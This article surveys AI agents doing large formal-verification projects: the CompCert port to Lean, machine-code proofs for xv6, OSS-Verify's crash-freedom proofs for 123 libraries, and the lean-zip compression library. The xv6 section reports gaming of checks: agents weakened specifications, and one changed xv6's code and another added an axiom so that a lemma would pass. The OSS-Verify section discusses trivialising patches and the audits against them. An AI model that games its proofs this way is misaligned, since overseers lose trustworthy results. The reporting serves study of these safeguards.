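Studies of shorter statements give mixed evidence about how often models make such mistakes. *Minif2f in Rocq*, by Viennot, Baudart and colleagues, reports that experts who checked 150 translations of competition problems found only three errors. Wu and colleagues took 322 translations that Lean had accepted and used an automatic check to try to prove each one equivalent to the original statement. This succeeded for 54%, but the proof search was limited and may have missed some correct translations.

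A stronger method is to prove that each translation matches its source. In February 2026, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* did this for all 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook. A tool imported each Lean translation back into Rocq, where an agent had to prove it equivalent to the original. The agents completed 97% of the statements without help. People solved six difficult ones, and the agents then finished the rest.

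Theorem Labs required each Rocq statement and its Lean translation to imply each other and to have corresponding parts, so a claim about numbers and addition had to remain a claim about matching numbers and addition. Mutual implication alone was too weak because any two true statements imply each other, so `True` would count as a correct translation of a true statement such as "my C++ compiler is correct".

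This method would have ruled out the 1,091 erased statements without an audit, but it requires long proofs. About 6,000 lines of textbook statements needed roughly 215,000 lines of equivalence proof. Nobody has yet used the method on a project as large as CompCert.

Moving to Lean also changes the trusted computing base. Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime replace Rocq's kernel and the OCaml tools that turned CompCert into a working program. The Lean version still uses CompCert's unverified C parser and assembly printer, and needs extra unverified code to exchange data with them.

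### The optimisation trial

Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents could improve the compiler more easily in Lean. They asked three models to make compiled programs run faster while keeping the correctness theorem. Each model had one run of 24 active hours on the Rocq version and another on the Lean version. The table shows how much less time the compiled programs took than with the original CompCert:

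| Model | 29 small programs: Rocq | 29 small programs: Lean | Ten SPEC benchmark runs: Rocq | Ten SPEC benchmark runs: Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.3% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's Lean run is impressive whatever the reason for the gap. Without further human input, the model added three verified optimisations. One was loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body so that the compiler can optimise several iterations together. In Rocq, the model only adjusted existing optimisations. However, its improved Lean compiler took about twice as long as the original CompCert to compile programs, while its Rocq compiler took only 5% longer.

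Some of the 11.7% predates the run, because the Lean compiler that Astra started from already produced programs that took 1.8% less time than the original compiler's across all 39 tests. Measured from that starting point, Astra's improvement was about 9%, still much larger than the 2.3% from its Rocq run.

The measurements are also noisy. The same Lean starting version was 1.8% faster than the original in one set of runs, 3.2% faster in another and 0.4% slower in a third. Only Kimi's final compilers ran on identical inputs alongside a fresh measurement of the original. In that comparison, Lean was ahead by less than two percentage points on the small programs and slightly behind on the SPEC runs.

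Even with perfect measurements, one run per environment could not show why Astra did better in Lean. An agent may happen to try loop unrolling early in one run and spend the rest of its time improving it, but miss the idea in another. Astra also had more chances to find something useful in Lean, where it completed full builds of 106 variants, compared with 40 in Rocq. That difference could reflect Lean's proof automation, the model's greater skill with Lean, or how the two projects organise their files and builds. Repeated runs would show how much the results vary by chance, but separating these explanations would also require changing one factor at a time.

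## Verifying the xv6 operating system down to its machine code

CompCert's developers dealt with compiler mistakes by verifying the compiler. The alternative is to prove theorems about the machine code itself, which removes the need to trust the compiler. This is tedious because one line of C can become several instructions, and a small edit can change instructions throughout the program. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had Claude Code agents do most of this work for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system.

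MIT developed xv6 for teaching in 2006 and later ported it to RISC-V, an open processor design, according to MIT PDOS's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days. Xv6's developers, who include Kaashoek, did not write it with verification in mind. The researchers fixed bugs and removed some debugging features but otherwise changed little in xv6.

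### What the system may print

The main theorem describes what may appear on the console, depending on what the user types:

| Input | Output the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| `echo hello world` | `hello world`, or a listed error such as `exec echo failed` |
| `echo again > f`, then `cat f` after a reboot | `again`, or a listed error |
| `seccomp xx`, which runs an unverified program xx in a sandbox | Anything until the next reboot, after which the usual rules apply again |
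| `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell | Anything, even after a reboot |

The listed errors cover situations such as running out of memory. If the user typed `echo foo` and the system printed `bar`, that would violate the theorem. In the last row, the user has destroyed the program that reads commands, so nothing can be guaranteed about the output. The theorem still guarantees that xv6's own data structures stay intact. In outline:

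```
For every run of the machine model that starts with
the xv6 binary in memory and the original disk image:
  xv6's invariants hold at every step, and
  if the user has typed only commands the theorem covers,
    the console output is a legal response to them.
```

This theorem only rules out wrong output, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds.

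### What has to work for the text to appear

To run `echo`, the shell asks xv6 to create a process and load the program from disk. The output can be correct in every possible run only if xv6 copes with all of the following:

- **Several cores.** Eight processor cores run at once, and xv6 can move a process from one to another.
- **Interrupts.** A timer or device can interrupt a core between two instructions, even while it is running xv6's own code.
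- **Page tables.** These translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. A wrong entry could let a program overwrite xv6.
- **Disk transfers.** The disk controller writes directly to memory while the cores keep running.
- **Power failures.** The power can fail at any moment, and the files must be consistent after a reboot.

To cover power failures, the proof has to account for how the disk writes individual sectors. Before changing a file, xv6 writes the new blocks to a log on the disk, followed by a header that lists them. After a reboot, it reads the header and finishes the listed changes, so a half-written header could corrupt the disk. A block occupies two sectors, and the disk is guaranteed only to write each sector completely or not at all. The header fits in the first 124 bytes of its block, and therefore in one sector. The proof uses this to show that a power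 failure leaves either the old header or the new one.

The proof also covers programs that nobody has verified. Whatever instruction such a program executes, it either stays within its own memory or returns control to xv6. The researchers discovered during the proof that an ordinary RISC-V program can put its core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but they had to extend an invariant to allow it.

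### From the processor model to the theorem

The lowest layer is the official RISC-V model, written in Sail, a language for describing processors. The model breaks each instruction into steps, such as fetching it from memory, decoding it and translating addresses. A tool converts the model into Rocq. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, other devices and power failures.

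The steps of eight cores and several devices can interleave in far too many ways for a proof to treat each one separately. The researchers therefore built MachCSL, a framework based on Iris, in which a proof follows one core at a time. Sammler, Hammond and colleagues (2022) had already used Iris with Sail models, but for small pieces of code running on one core.

Suppose two cores each add 1 to a variable `count`. The compiled code loads the value, adds 1 and stores the result. If both cores load 0 before either stores, `count` ends at 1 instead of 2. A lock prevents this. It is a memory cell that contains 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. In separation logic, its invariant is:

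```
(lock ↦ 0 ∗ count ↦ n, for some n)   or   lock ↦ 1
```

To take the lock, a core runs `acquire`, which uses an instruction that writes 1 to the cell and returns the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, so `acquire` tries again. If it was 0, ownership of `count` passes from the invariant to the core in the proof. The load, addition and store can then be verified as if no other core existed. When the core releases the lock, ownership of `count` must return to the invariant.

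Specifications of the form {P} C {Q} do not suit a processor, which never finishes and may jump to an interrupt handler at any time. In MachCSL, the specification of `acquire` says roughly that the core can safely start running `acquire` if it can safely keep running from the return address with ownership of `count`. Whoever uses the specification has to prove that condition. The agents combined such proofs, function by function, until they reached the code that runs at power-on.

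An adequacy theorem then turns the result into a statement about the machine model alone, without separation logic. To prove it, the agents had to show that all the invariants hold together at the start, because contradictory invariants would make every specification provable. This step exposed a bug in how xv6 writes to the console. It had two ways of doing so, one for its own messages and one for other programs. Each had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed ownership of the same output buffer. On the real system, the two could write at the same time and overflow the buffer.

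The theorem about `echo` needs one more invariant, that the program files are the original ones and the output so far is legal. The proofs of the shell, `echo` and the other programs show that their system calls preserve it.

### Why the compiler no longer has to be trusted

The machine model starts with the exact bytes that the ordinary build produces, and the theorem does not mention C. If the compiler had mistranslated a function, the agents would have been trying to prove a specification that the resulting instructions do not satisfy.

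The proof therefore has to account for whatever tricks the compiler used. At one point, xv6 divides a distance in memory by 360, the size of a record, to find the record's position in an array. Division is slow, so the compiler produced instructions that divide by 8 with a shift and then multiply by a constant M:

```
M = 0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5,  where  45 × M = 1  (modulo 2^64)

distance 720:  720 / 8 = 90 = 2 × 45
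               90 × M = 2 × (45 × M) = 2  (modulo 2^64)
```

The answer is 2, the same as 720 / 360. This works only because the distance is always a multiple of 360, and the agents had to prove that the shortcut is correct.

The seL4 team instead extended its existing proof about C to 64-bit RISC-V machine code by checking the compiler's output against the C code, as microkerneldude reports in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021). Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) says one reason to prove x86 programs at the binary level is that the proofs don't depend on the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the idea to many libraries.

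For xv6, the trusted computing base still includes Rocq's kernel, the machine model, and the scripts and tools that bring the binary and the Sail model into Rocq. The theorem's statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions from the project and about 21,000 lines of the processor model. Those lines are a lot to read, but they make up under 2% of the development.

To check the machine model, the researchers ran 77 small tests on an emulator and, where the hardware allowed, on a RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. In the most serious disk discrepancy, the model carried out requests in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. The researchers corrected the model and updated the driver's proof.

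### What the people and the agents did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich devised the overall plan, including MachCSL, and were heavily involved in choosing abstractions and intermediate specifications. The surviving records contain 6,058 of their prompts, totaling about 160,000 words, three times the length of their paper. Half the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as requests to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, they mostly told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

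The agents wrote nearly 1.27 million lines of Rocq, and conversion tools generated the rest. The agents ran for at least 2,153 hours in total, with up to eight sessions at once. The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the rent for several computers.

The agents were good at proving functions correct when the specifications were clear, but poor at finding the right abstractions. For the file system, they wrote specifications about the raw contents of disk blocks. These specifications became extremely long, and small changes broke them. The agents could finish the proofs only after the researchers made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories. The agents also needed help deciding which thread should own which data.

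When a task was too vague, an agent could keep adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. One agent, asked to prove that arbitrary user programs are safe, began stating theorems about every possible instruction and memory content. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discarded such work and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. They say this was because they had not fully understood these problems at first, and that they came to understand them better by watching the agents fail.

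At first, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents sometimes weakened the specification to make the proof easier. The researchers then moved specifications into separate files and told agents which files to edit. They reviewed most intermediate specifications only lightly and relied on later proofs to expose weak ones.

The theorem about power failures had a serious gap until near the end of the project. It assumed that every reboot began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about files that had been on the disk when the power failed. An agent had recorded the gap in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to archive the finished parts of the project and it replied that this part was unfinished.

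### Repairing the proofs after a change

A proof about a binary is unusually fragile. Adding one line to xv6 can move functions to new addresses and change instructions that refer to them, even in parts of the system that the edit did not touch. The agents updated the proof for a new version of xv6 26 times:

| | Repairs after changes to xv6 |
|---|---|
| Median agent time | 35 minutes |
| Median number of prompts | 2 |
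| Shortest and longest repair | 2 minutes and 12.2 hours |
| Median change to specifications and proofs | 2,822 lines |
| Share of the project's total agent time | 1.8% |

The times cover 25 of the 26 updates. Most edits were mechanical, and the agents wrote scripts to replace addresses. The longest repair followed a change that added a check to the C code, so the agent had to revise a specification as well as thousands of addresses.

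Changing an intermediate specification was generally slower, because many other proofs relied on it. While working on the `echo` theorem, the researchers repeatedly found that the system call specifications were too weak. Each revision took about an hour, and they often discovered the next weakness only afterwards.

The hardest changes came when the researchers adopted a more realistic memory model, in which cores can briefly see different values in the same cell. An agent spent about two days redesigning the proof for xv6's disk block cache and kept finding new problems. The researchers then asked two other agents to review the first agent's designs. The agents went through about ten rounds of criticism and revision in a few hours, and the first agent completed the proof two hours later.

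The agents later ported the whole development from Rocq to Lean, with much less supervision than the original had needed. Unlike the CompCert port, which more than doubled in length, this port is about half the size of the original, partly because the agents simplified the proofs.

### Bugs in xv6 and in the processor model

The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the operating-system kernel and one in the search program `grep`. One kernel bug concerned inodes, the records that describe files on the disk. When xv6 deleted a file, it marked the inode as free slightly before giving up its own reference to it. Another process could use the inode in between:

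| Step | Event | References to the inode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process A deletes a file and marks its inode as free | 1 |
| 2 | Process B creates a file that reuses the inode | 2 |
| 3 | B deletes its file but leaves the inode allocated, because A still has a reference | 1 |
| 4 | A gives up its reference without checking the inode again | 0 |

The inode then stays marked as in use until the next reboot, although no file needs it. This bug made it impossible to prove that the function that allocates inodes is correct. The agent didn't recognise the problem. In one attempt, it changed xv6's code to make the proof work, which the researchers noticed because the agent had no permission to publish changes to the official version. In another, it added an axiom, which showed up in an automatic report of the theorem's assumptions.

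Another bug involved the instruction cache, where a core keeps copies of instructions it has recently fetched. RISC-V does not require this cache to be updated when memory changes, so after xv6 loaded a new program into memory that an old one had used, a core could execute the old program's instructions. The researchers fixed this by adding an instruction that makes the core fetch up-to-date code. The first version of the proof, published in September 2026, could not have revealed the bug because its machine model had no instruction cache. A later revision added one.

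They also found a fault in the official RISC-V model. When a program uses a page of memory, the hardware records this in the page-table entry. In the model, core A could read a valid entry, core B could delete that entry to reclaim the page, and A could then write the old entry back. This would restore access to memory that xv6 might already have given to another program. The model's developers agreed this was an error, and the fix makes the hardware check and update the entry in one indivisible step.

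This fault was found because it made a necessary lemma false. It is harder to notice when a model leaves out something real hardware can do, because the omission tends to make proofs easier. For instance, the Sail model gives the cache for address translations exactly 64 entries in a fixed arrangement, while real processors can use other designs.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof does not cover progress, so xv6 could stop responding forever without violating the main theorem. The specification of `acquire` forces cores to take locks in a consistent order, which in practice prevents one common kind of deadlock, but the theorem does not guarantee this. xv6 can also halt deliberately when certain internal tables are full.

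There is also no proof of secrecy between processes. One process cannot corrupt another's memory, but the theorem does not rule out its learning something about the other's data.

The proof's memory model is also more restrictive than RISC-V's. It lets a core's reads happen out of order but makes its writes visible to other cores in order. RISC-V allows hardware to reorder some writes too, unless the program includes an instruction that prevents it. If xv6 lacked such an instruction where it needed one, the proof would not reveal the problem.

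These gaps, and the different hardware assumptions, limit any comparison with seL4:

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Interrupts during the operating-system kernel's own work | Handled at a few chosen points | Possible at any instruction while enabled |
| Address translation | Relies on assumptions about the hardware | Part of the machine model |
| Direct transfers between devices and memory | Outside the proof | Part of the machine model |
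| System calls always return | Proved | Not proved |
| Programs running on the system | Untrusted components cannot interfere with critical ones | Unverified programs cannot corrupt xv6, and seven verified programs produce only permitted output |

The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware and includes complete programs, while the seL4 proof guarantees that system calls finish. Comparing xv6's 102 days directly with seL4's 20 person-years would therefore be misleading. The 102 days are also elapsed time for two researchers, whose working hours are not recorded. They could build on Iris and the Sail model, which were not available to the seL4 team in 2009.

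## Proving that 123 open-source libraries do not crash under test

The researchers who verified xv6 first had to write a specification for it. Few software projects have a specification, or anyone who could write one, but many have automated tests. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported that Claude had used such tests as specifications and proved in Rocq that tests of 123 open-source libraries cannot crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Anthropic lists Zeldovich, one of the two xv6 researchers, as an author.

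### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzz testing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts with sample files, changes them at random and keeps the versions that reach new parts of the code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Each project supplies short test programs, here called fuzz tests, which take a string of bytes and pass it to the library.

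Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give an example of a small library that reads data in pieces. In simplified form, its `read` function and fuzz test look like this:

```
read(h, buffer, len):
  if h.pos >= h.size:  return 0
  if len > h.size:     len = h.size
  copy len bytes, starting at position h.pos, into buffer
  h.pos = h.pos + len

fuzz_test(input):
  h = open(input)
  if h exists:
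    read(h, buffer, 64)
    close(h)
```

Here `h.size` is the length of the input and `h.pos` is how far earlier reads have got. The buffer has room for 64 bytes.

A fuzzer can run this test billions of times and still try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2^64 different inputs of just eight bytes, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years.

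The Anthropic and Theorem pipeline, OSS-Verify, turns the test into a theorem automatically. It compiles the test and the library into a single program for RISC-V, the processor design that xv6 also uses. It then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. In outline, the theorem is:

```
For every input smaller than 64 MB,
every memory layout the model allows,
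and every response the modelled operating system can give:
  the compiled test ends normally.
```

Ending normally rules out crashes and failed assertions. Unlike the main xv6 theorem, it also rules out running forever.

Memory errors don't always cause a crash. For example, a program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may silently change whatever is stored next to it. OSS-Verify therefore compiles C and C++ libraries with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, two standard tools that insert checks into a program and stop it when a check fails. Released software usually leaves these checks out. According to Lim and colleagues, the proofs also show that different builds behave equivalently, presumably so that the result carries over to versions without the checks.

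Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. Proving that this test never stops with an error also proves that decompression always restores the original data.

### When a proof fails

If Claude can't finish a proof, either the proof needs a different argument or the program can crash. These can be hard to tell apart, as in the library above. Suppose Claude first tries to prove the false claim that `read` never copies anything from beyond the end of the data. If the data is 64 bytes long, earlier reads have reached position 40, and the caller asks for another 40 bytes, `read` copies 40 bytes although only 24 remain.

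For this fuzz test, the fault is in the proof. The test calls `read` only once, so `h.pos` is always 0 at that call. Claude can add that fact to the lemma as an assumption and finish the proof. If the test called `read` twice, some inputs could cause the crash, and no valid proof would exist.

In that case, Claude has to patch the library. The correct patch limits `len` to `h.size - h.pos`, the number of bytes left. OSS-Verify then compiles the patched library and generates a new theorem from the new program, and Claude tries again.

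Letting the prover edit the program is risky because Claude could make the theorem easy to prove by changing the library to return immediately on every input. Rocq would accept the proof of the unchanged theorem, but the library would be useless. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. Such a proof would be reassuring for the patch to `read`, because the old and new versions copy different amounts only when the old one would have gone past the end.

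When Claude patched a library, the theorem covers only the patched version. Anyone running an earlier release still has the bug.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Claude found hundreds of bugs this way. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET, gives the example of CVE-2026-56132 in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made libexpat overflow a buffer.

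Some of the other bugs appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Fuzzers rarely try such inputs, because short ones run faster and so allow many more attempts. As an illustration, suppose a parser reserves 128 bytes of memory for each comma in a file and stores the total in a 32-bit number, which can't hold 2^32 or more:

| Commas in the file | Bytes needed | Bytes the parser reserves |
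|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| 33,554,431 | 4,294,967,168 | 4,294,967,168 |
| 33,554,432 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 |

One comma too many makes the total wrap around to zero, and the parser then writes into memory it never reserved. A fuzzer would have to produce a file with more than 33 million commas to find this bug. Claude encounters it as soon as it has to prove that the total fits in 32 bits, because a file just under 64 MB can contain almost twice that many commas.

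The same example shows why the size limit matters. With a limit of 1 MB, the theorem would be true even though the bug remained. The actual theorems also don't cover bugs that need a 100 MB input. Raising the limit means changing one number in the specification, but Claude then has to redo the proof.

AI models can also look for bugs without attempting a proof, and Anthropic describes them as already good at it. But when a search finds nothing, developers can't tell whether the code is correct or the search missed a bug. A finished proof shows that the code is correct for everything the theorem covers.

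### 180 million lines of proof

Claude finished proofs for 239 fuzz tests, about two per library. OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, and that the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines, which is hard to reconcile with the length of a typical proof, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines would come to 143 million.

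The proofs are long even compared with seL4's, though much shorter per instruction than those for xv6:

| | Code | Proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009, without libraries | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 lines | Nearly 20 per line of C |
| xv6 | 8,725 instructions | About 1.6 million lines | About 180 per instruction |
| A typical fuzz test | 18,000 instructions | About 600,000 lines | About 33 per instruction |

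One reason is that machine code is more detailed than source code. A proof about source code can treat "copy `len` bytes" as a single step with a known effect. In machine code, the copy is a loop that loads some bytes, stores them, moves two addresses forward and checks whether to continue. Claude has to find an invariant for that loop and prove that every address stays within bounds.

The other reason is that the compiled program contains much more than the library under test. It includes the test, the inserted checks and the parts of the C standard library that the program uses, such as the code that starts it up and manages its memory. Testing a few hundred lines of C can therefore require a proof about thousands of instructions. The xv6 proof is probably longer per instruction because it must also account for eight cores, interrupts and power failures, whereas each fuzz test is a single-threaded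 program.

The trusted computing base consists of the fuzz test, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the software and hardware Rocq runs on. As with xv6, it does not include the compiler.

Although nobody has to read the proofs, a model still has to write them, and Lim and colleagues list the token cost among the things that must improve before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. They also list the reuse of proofs between libraries that depend on the same code. Reuse is harder for machine code than for source code because the same C function can end up at a different address in every program, so a proof about one copy may not apply to another.

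Maintaining the proofs takes further work. After a library changes, its developers can run the fuzzer again, but the old proof applies only to the old program. The xv6 agents repaired proofs quickly, which suggests that maintenance could be manageable, but xv6 was one project with researchers on hand, and OSS-Fuzz libraries change constantly.

### One fuzz test is not the whole library

The most serious outside criticism comes from Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, whose group has worked on fuzzing for more than a decade. They argue that a fuzz test makes a poor specification because its author wrote it to feed data into the library quickly, not to represent everything callers might do.

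Their `read` function makes the point. OSS-Verify can prove that its fuzz test never crashes, yet a program that uses the library correctly can trigger the bug by reading 64 bytes of data in two pieces:

| Call | `h.pos` before | Bytes left | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read(h, buffer, 40)` | 0 | 64 | 40 |
| `read(h, buffer, 40)` | 40 | 24 | 40 |

The second call copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. Reading in pieces is the normal way to use such a function, so the bug is in the library. Claude might notice it while looking for a proof, but the theorem can be proved without finding it, since the fuzz test never reads twice.

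Lim and colleagues made up this library, so the example isn't evidence that any of the 123 real ones has a similar bug, but it does show that a proof about a fuzz test can't rule one out. Many libraries have one main function that takes a whole file, and a single call to it may represent ordinary use well. A single call is less representative for libraries that keep track of something between calls, such as a position in a file or an open connection.

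A test that called the library's functions in random order would include calls that no correct program makes, such as reading from `h` after closing it. The test would crash because of the caller's mistake, and the theorem would be false even if the library had no bugs.

Lim and colleagues instead propose what they call a verification harness, a test that interprets its input as a list of calls and skips those that break the library's rules. For example, the byte 1 could mean `open`, 2 could mean `read` with the next byte as the length, and 3 could mean `close`:

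```
input:   1     2 40     2 40     3
calls:   open  read 40  read 40  close
```

Every allowed sequence of calls now corresponds to some input, so proving that no input crashes the test also proves that no correct use crashes the library. The theorem has the same form as before, and OSS-Verify could take the new test without modification. An attempted proof would fail at the second `read` and expose the bug.

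In Lim and colleagues' system, one agent extracts the rules for using a library from its code and documentation. A second agent writes the test, and a third expresses the rules about order in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "after `close`, no `read` until the next `open`". The system then makes sure that the test enforces those rules, and the researchers check the result by hand. If a rule is too strict, the test skips legitimate calls and can hide a bug. If it is too loose, errors caused by incorrect calls are mistaken for bugs in the library.

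The new theorems are also harder to prove. For the original fuzz test, it was enough to know that `h.pos` is 0. For a sequence of any length, Claude would need a fact that stays true after every call, for example that `h.pos` is never greater than `h.size`. Real libraries keep much more information between calls. Lim and colleagues have published such tests for 29 libraries as challenges for other researchers, so we don't yet know how many of them today's agents can prove.

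The criticism is partly about the word "verified". Lim and colleagues worry that people will read it as a claim about the entire library. Keles, who is generally optimistic about formal verification, similarly complains that people use "formally verified" for very different things. An accurate label for one of these libraries would have to name the fuzz test, the library version, the size limit and the platform.

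### RISC-V proofs and x86 computers

The proofs apply to a platform on which few people run these libraries. They cover RISC-V programs that include all their code in one file and use musl, a small C standard library. As Leip notes, Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users have x86 or ARM processors and glibc, a much larger C library. Users' programs also usually load glibc from a separate file at startup, so the exact code that will run isn't fixed in advance.

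A RISC-V proof is still good evidence about other computers, because most of a library's source code is the same everywhere, but the same C code can behave differently on different processors. On Linux, a C variable of type `char` normally ranges from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86. If a parser uses such a variable to look up an entry in a table of 256, the byte 200 selects entry 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it becomes −56 and the parser reads memory before the start of the table. A correct proof about the RISC-V program would not rule out this bug on x86.

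Two companies, Zellic and V12, are working on proofs for x86. Leip explains why this is harder than for RISC-V by comparing two versions of `strcmp`, a function that checks whether two pieces of text match and, if not, which comes first. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of them branches. The glibc version for the processor they chose has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. A simple C program with glibc also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own code.

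They published their first result, a Lean proof about a complete x86 program with glibc, on 30 October 2026, about six weeks after starting. The proof covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem is more limited than those of OSS-Verify in some ways. It assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses memory requests, and it allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. Like OSS-Verify, it covers only single-threaded programs that include all their code in one file.

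### Proofs of more than the absence of crashes

A library can pass every fuzz test without crashing and still give wrong answers. Anthropic and Theorem also tried stronger specifications on two programs. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, follows RFC 1950, the public standard for its data format.

The other program was an interpreter for part of Python. Claude wrote it in Rust, then proved in Verus that it behaves like CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Verus checks proofs with an SMT solver, so this guarantee relies on that solver rather than on Rocq's kernel.

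To prove that a program behaves like CPython, Claude needed a formal description of what CPython does, and that description could be wrong. The team therefore ran the new interpreter and CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences because it compares the interpreter only with the formal description, not with CPython itself.

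## A verified compression library and the bugs outside its proofs

In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude agents write a compression library called lean-zip in Lean. The agents also proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That April, automated testing found two bugs that the proofs did not cover, one in lean-zip and one in Lean itself.

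### The round-trip theorem

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a C compression library that countless systems use. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude first wrote a readable implementation, then ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. De Moura writes that this took minimal human guidance, though in an interview with The Peterman Post he mentions that Morrison started with a "very complicated prompt".

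The main theorem is that for any data smaller than 1 GB, and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original:

```
size(data) < 2^30   implies   decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The size limit comes from the proof rather than the file format. The agents gave the decompressor a limited amount of fuel, as in the CertiRocq proof, and could complete the proof with a 1 GB limit. A newer version, presented by Lean in June 2026, lets the caller set a maximum output size and covers any data that fits within it.

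### Two functions can agree and both be wrong

The theorem relates lean-zip's two functions to each other, but not to the zlib format. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it too. A more realistic mistake would be for both functions to use the wrong byte order for the checksum at the end of a zlib file. Every round trip would still work, but other programs would reject lean-zip's files and lean-zip would reject theirs. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, because it applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced.

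The agents proved similar theorems for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method inside both formats. These are also round-trip theorems, so they don't show that the code follows the format. De Moura also describes work on a faster version, with a proof that it behaves like the readable one, but the faster version would repeat any misreading of the format. The evidence that lean-zip follows the format therefore comes from zlib's tests.

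Closing the gap requires a specification of the format itself, as in Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's zlib follows the public standard. Senjak (2018) wrote a specification of DEFLATE in Rocq, partly because the official standard is hard to read. Nobody can prove that a formal specification matches an English document, so Senjak tested the Rocq specification on a standard collection of files.

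It's easy to leave something out of such a specification. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder uses a table of states, in which each state stands for a symbol and determines which states can come next. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the function that builds the table:

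- The table has the right number of states.
- Each symbol has as many states as its probability calls for.
- Every step leads to a state that exists.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states can lead there.

In a 16-state example, symbol B has five states, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, covering every next state once. But none of the four properties specifies where each state belongs in the table. If someone shuffled the rows, all four would still hold, but the decoder would turn valid files into nonsense. The author also tested the function against three sample tables from the standard, and those tests do check the order.

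### 105 million test runs

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test of lean-zip in April 2026. The blog's author gave a Claude agent the code without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known kinds of zlib vulnerability.

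In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. By contrast, the 2026 release notes for zlib, the C version, list several security fixes, including one for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

The clean result is probably due more to the Lean language than to the round-trip theorem. Ordinary Lean code can't write past the end of an array, so an unverified library in Lean might have done as well. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory errors, so the test adds little evidence that lean-zip follows the zlib format.

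### Two bugs from one unchecked number

A ZIP archive records a size for each file it contains. lean-zip's archive reader asked for that many bytes without checking whether the archive was that long. It passed the request to the Lean runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes, because each array has a 24-byte header. It stores this sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero at 2^64:

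| Size given in the archive (n) | 24 + n | Bytes the runtime tries to allocate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,024 | Works normally |
| 2^62, about 4.6 billion GB | 2^62 + 24 | 2^62 + 24 | Runs out of memory and stops |
| 2^64 − 1 | 2^64 + 23 | 23 | Writes past the end of the array |

In the last row, the array is too small to hold its own header, and the runtime then copies data from the file into the memory after the array. A 156-byte archive can trigger either bug. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. A fix was awaiting review when the author last updated the post.

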